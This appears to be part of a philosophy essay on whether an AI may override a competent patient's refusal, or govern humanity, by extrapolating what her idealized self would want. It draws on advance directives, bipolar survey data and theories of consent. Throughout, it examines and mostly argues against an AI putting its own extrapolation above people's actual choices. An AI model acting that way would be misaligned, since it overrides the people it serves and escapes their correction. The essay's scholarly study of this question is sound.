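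Asking the patient again is a serious check on the AI's claim about her idealized self only if her answer could show that the claim is wrong. If she still disagrees, someone can always say she hasn't reflected enough. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand what she will learn and how long she will have, and count a refusal at the end as evidence against the claim. In the refusing case, the patient's answer is some evidence against the claim, but it isn't decisive, because she hasn't gone through every past episode and still cares what her colleagues think.

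### When several methods agree

Supporters could instead ask several AIs, built by different people from different data, what the patient's idealized self would want. If they all predict that she would accept admission, the answer is less likely to come from a quirk in one of them. If their predictions differ, we should trust all of the AIs less.

But we can't tell how strongly the AIs' agreement supports their answer without knowing how accurate they are. Suppose two AIs are each right 70 per cent of the time about a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, they are right about 84 per cent of the time. If each is right only 30 per cent of the time, their shared answer is right about 16 per cent of the time. For ordinary preferences, researchers can check the AIs' accuracy by asking people. They can't do this for idealized selves, and agreement alone doesn't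 show whether the AIs are usually right or usually wrong.

Two language models that learned from much of the same text could share a mistaken idea of what a reflective person is like. Similarly, a patient's husband and sister may both predict that she would refuse a ventilator because each of them would refuse one.

If the AIs use different idealization conditions, their agreement is evidence that the choice of conditions doesn't matter much for this decision. That would be reassuring after the four-to-four split among the patient's eight idealized selves. But the AIs could still all be wrong about what a woman in those conditions would say.

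### Predicting the results of real reflection

The best substitute is to have people actually reflect and see whether an AI can predict where they end up. Researchers could ask volunteers about a decision, such as whether to accept early admission at the first signs of an episode. The AI would record a prediction of what each volunteer will say after a week of reading about the options and talking to former patients. At the end of the week, the researchers would ask again.

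Because preferences drift anyway, some volunteers should answer twice without spending the week reflecting. The researchers should also compare the AI's predictions with the simple rule that nobody changes her mind. If 80 out of 100 volunteers keep their original answer, that rule is right 80 per cent of the time, and the AI has to do better by identifying who will change and in which direction. Someone other than the AI should choose what the volunteers read, because otherwise the AI could make its predictions come true by steering them.

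Earp and colleagues suggest a related study for ordinary predictors. Researchers could follow people who are close to losing capacity, ask for their wishes shortly beforehand, and ask again if they recover. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* suggests starting with less serious matters where the answers arrive sooner, such as how people will react to exam results or news about a job.

If an AI did well in many studies like these, we would have a good reason to listen to its predictions about what another week of thought might change. We would know much less about Yudkowsky's Fred after fifty more years of growing up. Suppose the AI has a 95 per cent chance of being right about each year's changes and has to get every year right to end up with the right Fred. Its chance of doing so is about 8 per cent. This may be too pessimistic, since some mistakes might cancel out and some people might reach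 the same conclusion by different routes. But week-long studies couldn't show whether this happens.

Real reflection also can't reproduce every idealization condition. Volunteers can read about hospital admission, but they can't stop caring about their colleagues' opinions for a week at a researcher's request. If some happened to stop caring, researchers could compare them with the others, but the two groups would probably differ in other ways too.

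A short version of this check is practical for the patient in the refusing case, because the AI expects her next episode in weeks, not days. The AI could record its prediction that she will accept admission after spending a few days going over her past episodes with someone she trusts. If she agrees to do this and then accepts admission, the hospital has her consent and doesn't need to appeal to her idealized self. If she still refuses, the AI's prediction was wrong, and nobody can ask a more idealized version of her whether she would accept.

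## Whether authorizing extrapolation in advance closes the gap

Supporters could avoid some of these problems by having the real patient authorize the extrapolation in advance. Suppose that last year, while well, the patient in the refusing case signed this instruction: "If an AI works out that my idealized self would accept a treatment, give it to me, even if I object." The AI now reports that her idealized self would accept admission, and she objects.

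Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts no longer applies to someone who authorized the extrapolation in advance, because she actually consented. If consent is a power, she has exercised it and is answerable for doing so.

But her instruction doesn't specify which idealized self she means. She might mean someone like any of the eight women described earlier, of whom four accept admission and four refuse. Unless she chooses, whoever runs the AI will choose for her. She could write the idealization conditions into the instruction, for instance by requiring that her idealized self vividly remember the hospital ward, but she would have to guess which conditions will matter later. If the AI told her what answer each set of conditions would produce, she wouldn't need an idealized self, because she could write down whether she wants to be admitted.

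### Appointing someone to decide

People already sign documents that leave later decisions open. With a health-care power of attorney, a patient appoints someone to decide for her if she becomes unable to. *Position statement of the Brazilian Society of Nephrology*, which concerns refusing and stopping dialysis, explains that a patient can have both a power of attorney and a living will, a directive about end-of-life treatment. If something happens that she didn't foresee, her representative decides according to her presumed wishes.

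A patient can validly appoint her brother to decide for her without knowing what he will decide, so ignorance of the outcome doesn't by itself invalidate an authorization. But she does know her brother, and when the time comes, he can talk to her doctors, notice that she is frightened, and change his mind. Other people can ask him for his reasons, and a court can remove him if he abuses his position.

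An idealized self can't do any of this, so in practice the patient's instruction appoints the AI and tells it what method to use. That could be a reasonable choice for someone with a careless brother. But the AI's permission would then come from her appointing it, just as her brother's would. If she had told the AI to follow her rabbi's advice instead, it would have the same permission. She may choose the method because she thinks her idealized self is wise, but that wisdom doesn't authorize the AI.

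An instruction like this would help most in the case where the patient signed nothing. If she had signed one while well, the AI would be acting as her agent during an episode in which she can't decide for herself. The case where the patient refuses is different because she still has capacity, and an ordinary health-care power of attorney wouldn't let her brother overrule her.

### What patients say they want

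Many patients don't want doctors to follow their directives to the letter. Sehgal and colleagues (1992), in *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, interviewed 150 dialysis patients who had capacity. They asked each patient whether to continue dialysis if she developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. Then they asked how much leeway her doctor and surrogate should have to override that answer if doing so would be best for her. Their answers varied widely:

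| Leeway to override the directive | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| A little | 19% |
| A lot | 11% |
| Complete | 31% |

Sixty-one per cent of the patients would allow at least a little leeway. Supporters of advance authorization can reasonably say that these patients treat their instructions as provisional and want someone to use judgment later. But giving every surrogate complete leeway would go against the wishes of the other 39 per cent, so we need to ask each patient. The patients were also giving leeway to a doctor and a surrogate, not to a prediction about themselves.

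Patients seem to care who gets the leeway. In *Dialysis patients' preferences for family-based advance care planning* (1999), 91 per cent of patients wanted to include their families in future discussions, while 36 per cent wanted to include doctors. They were most comfortable with laws that would let their families make end-of-life decisions for them.

Patients also seem fairly open to preference predictors. Refolo and colleagues describe a survey by Wendler and others in which 1,169 patients imagined losing capacity in a car accident. Of these, 78.9 per cent would want a predictor used in decisions about their treatment, and 15.2 per cent wouldn't. In a much smaller study, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported predictors. The other five thought decisions should be based on the patient's best interests instead.

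These people were considering a tool that would help somebody else decide. In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, researchers described a similarly limited tool to German doctors. It would assist doctors or a patient's representatives when the patient had no valid directive and they knew little about her preferences. Even so, Refolo and colleagues report that the doctors had significant concerns.

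People are much less willing to let an AI make the decision itself. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* surveyed about 20 members of patient and family advisory councils. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they gave an average of 4.29 to the statement that AI has a role in health care, but only 1.38 to letting it make treatment decisions on its own. The sample was small and highly educated, but in *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71 per cent of respondents likewise thought that doctors should be responsible for decisions involving AI, and only 9 per cent disagreed.

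Consent to a predictor also may not come from the patient herself. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues would accept a surrogate's permission to use the patient's data if they couldn't get her own. And even if their predictor estimated that she would like an AI to decide for her, she wouldn't have actually authorized it to do so.

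### Support for self-binding directives

The best evidence about binding instructions comes from people with bipolar disorder. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed an internet survey that a British charity sent to its mailing list in 2017. Respondents were asked whether it was a good idea for a person to state that she wants her care plan respected even if she no longer agrees with it during an episode. Of 932 people with the condition, 719 (77 per cent) answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes", although van Melle and colleagues report 69 per cent for the same survey.

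The survey also asked people why they thought so. Gergel and colleagues kept the 565 answers that showed a clear understanding of the idea. Of the people who gave them, 82 per cent endorsed self-binding directives, 7 per cent were ambivalent and 12 per cent rejected them. Many had relevant experience, since 62 per cent had been in hospital for their mental health and about a third had been detained.

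By far the most common reason for supporting the directives, mentioned by 89 per cent of supporters, was that illness distorts a person's thinking. One supporter wrote that permitting staff to detain her "gives back the power to me." But 40 per cent of those who rejected the directives believed that a person's thinking can still be valid during illness. One of them enjoyed being manic and found it productive.

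These figures probably overstate support among people with bipolar disorder generally. Only about 1,100 of the roughly 20,000 people on the mailing list completed the survey or a parallel one for carers. The question also began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which might have encouraged agreement. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier analysis of the same survey, found more interest in self-binding among people who trusted mental health services and among people who had experienced compulsory treatment.

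The supporters' main reason also doesn't apply to the refusing case. They wanted staff to follow what they really think when they are well, and most seemed to assume that a directive would take effect only after they had lost capacity. The patient in the refusing case is well, so the same reasoning would favour following what she says now over what her idealized self would say.

### Consenting to an unknown answer

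Someone who signs a Ulysses contract knows roughly what will happen to her. P, the former electrician, chose his own warning signs after many admissions. The table compares what the signer decides in each kind of document.

| Document | What she settles | What someone decides later | Who decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulysses contract | The warning signs and the treatment | Whether the signs have appeared and, on most models, whether she has lost capacity | Her clinicians, sometimes with a judge |
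| Directive with leeway | The treatment she prefers | Whether to depart from it for her good | Her doctor and surrogate |
| Power of attorney | Who will speak for her | Her treatment, within any limits she sets | The person she chose |
| Consent to a predictor | That others may consult a prediction | Whether to follow the prediction | Her surrogate and doctors |
| Instruction to follow her idealized self | That an AI should extrapolate what she wants | The answer, and any idealization conditions she left open | The AI and whoever runs it |

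Even a directive that names its conditions can be hard to apply. *Translation of patients' advance directives in intensive care units* describes a German study of 477 patients who died in intensive care, 13 per cent of whom had directives. Doctors decided that half of these directives didn't apply because the patients weren't in the conditions described. But researchers who later reviewed the medical records found that 89 per cent of the patients with directives had been in those conditions. If doctors and researchers can disagree this much about whether a patient's condition matches a written description, we should expect more trouble with a phrase like "what I would want on reflection."

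Spelling out a likely conflict in advance seems to help a little. *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia* describes a German survey about a directive that refused life-saving treatment if the writer could no longer recognize her family. A quarter of respondents said they wouldn't follow it if she got pneumonia. When the directive added that doctors should withhold antibiotics even if she seemed content, 16.3 per cent still wouldn't. The patient who instructed the AI also anticipated a conflict, since she told it to treat her even if she objected. But she didn't know what she might later object to, whereas the dementia patient specified which treatment to withhold.

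Supporters can point out that people often bind themselves to decisions they can't predict. Two companies may agree to let an arbitrator settle their disputes, and the loser has to pay even if the ruling surprises it. A patient having surgery may let her surgeon deal with whatever he finds. Being open-ended doesn't make either consent invalid.

But each of these agreements has limits that the people involved understand. The arbitrator can decide who owes money under the contract, but has no say over the marriage of the losing company's director. The surgeon may remove an unexpected growth, but can't decide where the patient should live. Someone can be well enough informed to agree to an unknown answer if she knows the range of possible answers and can accept the worst of them.

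By this test, the patient could validly let an AI choose between two hospitals she knows, or admit her for up to three days during an episode. It would be much harder for her to give informed consent to whatever she would want after fifty more years of growing up. Yudkowsky says that a real person would find the results of long-distance extrapolation incomprehensible, so she can't have weighed them before signing. Extrapolation is also most useful for finding the answers she is least able to foresee, since she could probably reach the others by thinking for a week.

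People do make some choices, such as having a first child, without being able to imagine the result. But parents know what sort of commitment they are making, and they go on making their own decisions about it. A general instruction to follow an idealized self could affect any part of the signer's life, and someone else would make the decisions.

### Whether she can change her mind

Some respondents to the bipolar survey worried that they would change their minds and forget to update the plan. One, who described her family as controlling, was daunted by the thought of being bound by the plan forever. An ordinary directive partly addresses this worry, because its writer can withdraw it while she has capacity.

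If the same rule applies to the patient's instruction, her refusal today can cancel it, as long as she makes clear that she no longer wants the AI to follow her idealized self. When she refuses, the instruction would therefore have no effect unless she wanted it to, and in that case she could agree to go into hospital.

Supporters could make the instruction binding even while she has capacity. A competent person could then not withdraw permission for something she could not have foreseen. Most doctors wouldn't enforce an ordinary Ulysses contract in these circumstances, even though it names the treatment. This instruction doesn't name one, so the case for making it binding is weaker.

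A reasonable compromise might be for a withdrawal to take effect only after 48 hours, so that the patient can't cancel the instruction in a moment of panic. This resembles the appointment that Standing and Lawlor would require before a patient cancels her contract. She would still lack the final say for two days, so the AI shouldn't be able to do anything irreversible in that time. If she still refuses after that, the AI has to let her go home.

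### Billions of people who signed nothing

Advance authorization can close the gap only for people who have given it. Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating the volition of humankind, which includes billions of people who have never heard of the idea. Even if a million people authorized it, they couldn't do so for anyone else, including people who haven't been born.

A referendum might give the AI some authority, though it wouldn't be the same as everyone signing. Democracies regularly impose laws on people who voted against them. But the losing side can campaign to repeal a law and vote again at the next election. If the AI answered only to people's idealized selves, voters who came to regret the referendum might have no way to reverse it.

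Enoch argues that theories that base legitimate political authority on hypothetical consent are hopeless, because sovereignty matters so much in politics. He imagines two people who reach an impasse over a policy. One then coerces the other and insists that this is no threat to her liberty, because her own deeper commitments support the policy. Enoch finds this "entirely ludicrous". He accepts that fitting everyone's deep commitments counts in favour of a political arrangement, but argues that a dictatorship that governs in line with those commitments is still a dictatorship if the people it governs have no say.

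Enoch also mentions, but sets aside, a practical worry that we might not want the state to decide which of its citizens' commitments are deep and which are superficial. An AI that extrapolated everyone's volition would have to do this for everyone in the world.

Supporters might reply that our idealized selves would probably want us to govern ourselves, so the AI would hand power back. That would be a good result, but the AI would still have made the decision for us. The same is true of a dictator who resigns because he concludes that his subjects would want him to, since he would have stayed if he had concluded otherwise.

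Enoch's argument applies to an AI that rules people, but an AI can do some things for humanity without ruling anyone. An AI that invented a malaria vaccine and offered it to people wouldn't need authority over them, because they could turn the vaccine down. It could even use extrapolated volition to decide which vaccine to invent first. It would need authority if it made vaccination compulsory on the grounds that people's idealized selves would accept the vaccine.

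### When refusing consent is wrong

David Estlund offers what may be the strongest argument for authority without actual consent. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argues that a person can come under someone's authority because it would be wrong for her to refuse it. He calls this *normative consent*. In his example, a flight attendant is organizing help for the injured after a plane crash. She tells a passenger to do as she says, and he refuses. Estlund thinks the refusal is wrong and therefore has no effect, so the passenger has the same duty to obey her as if he had agreed.

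This avoids Dworkin's objection, because Estlund doesn't claim the passenger has agreed to anything. It also avoids the problem of choosing among idealized selves, because it depends on what the actual passenger ought to do. Someone could argue in the same way that if only a powerful AI can prevent a catastrophe, it would be wrong to refuse it authority, so nobody's refusal counts.

However, the passenger may have to help simply because people are injured. If so, normative consent adds nothing, just as hypothetical consent adds nothing if the transitivity argument succeeds. Estlund can reply that the passenger has to follow the attendant's instructions in particular, even if he would have organized the help differently. That seems right in an emergency, when someone has to coordinate it.

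Enoch raises another difficulty in a footnote about Arthur Kuflik, who also connects hypothetical consent with autonomy. He asks how we can respect a person's authority by respecting a decision she should have made but didn't. Estlund could answer that he aims to explain why she has a duty to obey, not to show respect for her choices. But a supporter of the idealized self who gave this answer could no longer claim to be doing what the person had chosen.

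Normative consent doesn't help with the refusing case, because the patient does nothing wrong by staying out of hospital. Her choice may be unwise, but it is hers to make. It also isn't clearly wrong for people to refuse to give an AI general authority over the world. They may reasonably distrust whoever built it, or prefer an AI with a much smaller job. The flight attendant's authority ends once the passengers are safe, while an AI that acted on humanity's extrapolated volition might have no natural stopping point.

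Estlund uses normative consent to defend democracy rather than rule by the wise, and he warns against assuming that knowing better entitles someone to be in charge. An idealized self knows better by definition, so anyone who uses his theory to defend the idealized self's authority still has to show that refusing it that authority would be wrong.

### Agreement on what AI may do

People could also agree on rules for AI instead of having it work out what they would all want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI should follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car, for example, should obey the rules of the road. A personal assistant should help its user make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best when the choice is hard. Such an assistant would tell the patient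 in the refusing case what it had predicted and leave the decision to her.

It isn't entirely clear whether the proposal relies on actual or hypothetical agreement. Much of it is about actual agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to negotiate standards together and call for democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI systems. They write that if we are going to align AI with standards we would collectively endorse, we had better make sure that "a 'we' exists to endorse them."

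But they also consider what to do if people don't agree. They suggest, among other things, giving AI systems the norms that people *would* agree on, which is related to what psychologists call virtual bargaining. They think this will generally be necessary when an agreement has gaps, and that it would make actual negotiations less demanding and less frequent. They also want standards that people can justify to everyone affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. An AI could try to apply that test without asking anyone.

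Hypothetical agreement seems harmless when it fills a gap in an actual agreement. If a fallen tree blocks the road and no rule covers this, a self-driving car can reasonably do what the people who wrote the rules would have wanted. This is like replacing the drug in the patient's contract after she becomes allergic to it. The rule writers can also read about what the car did and write a new rule.

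Extrapolation is more troubling when there has been no agreement. Suppose two countries can't agree on how AI may manage a river they share. An AI calculates the deal they would have reached and starts opening the dams. Somebody had to decide how well informed the imaginary negotiators were and what would happen if the talks failed, and different assumptions would send the water to different farms. Neither country has agreed to the result, so Enoch's objection applies here too.

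Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting what people need to agree on. When an AI has little effect on outsiders, its users can each use it as they choose. Where it could do serious harm to others, the researchers hope people will negotiate at least minimal safety standards. They also think people will agree much more easily on a few norms than on a single ranking of every possible outcome. People can live very different lives under the same safety rules, so setting those rules doesn't require knowing what everyone's idealized self would want.

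Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, similarly think that the principles for AI assistants, which include laws, are best understood as the outcome of fair deliberation by society. Fair deliberation could be purely imagined, but a law needs a real legislature. If a parliament passed a law letting hospitals act on predictions about patients' idealized selves, the patient in the refusing case wouldn't have consented to admission, but she would at least know who had made the rule and could campaign against it.
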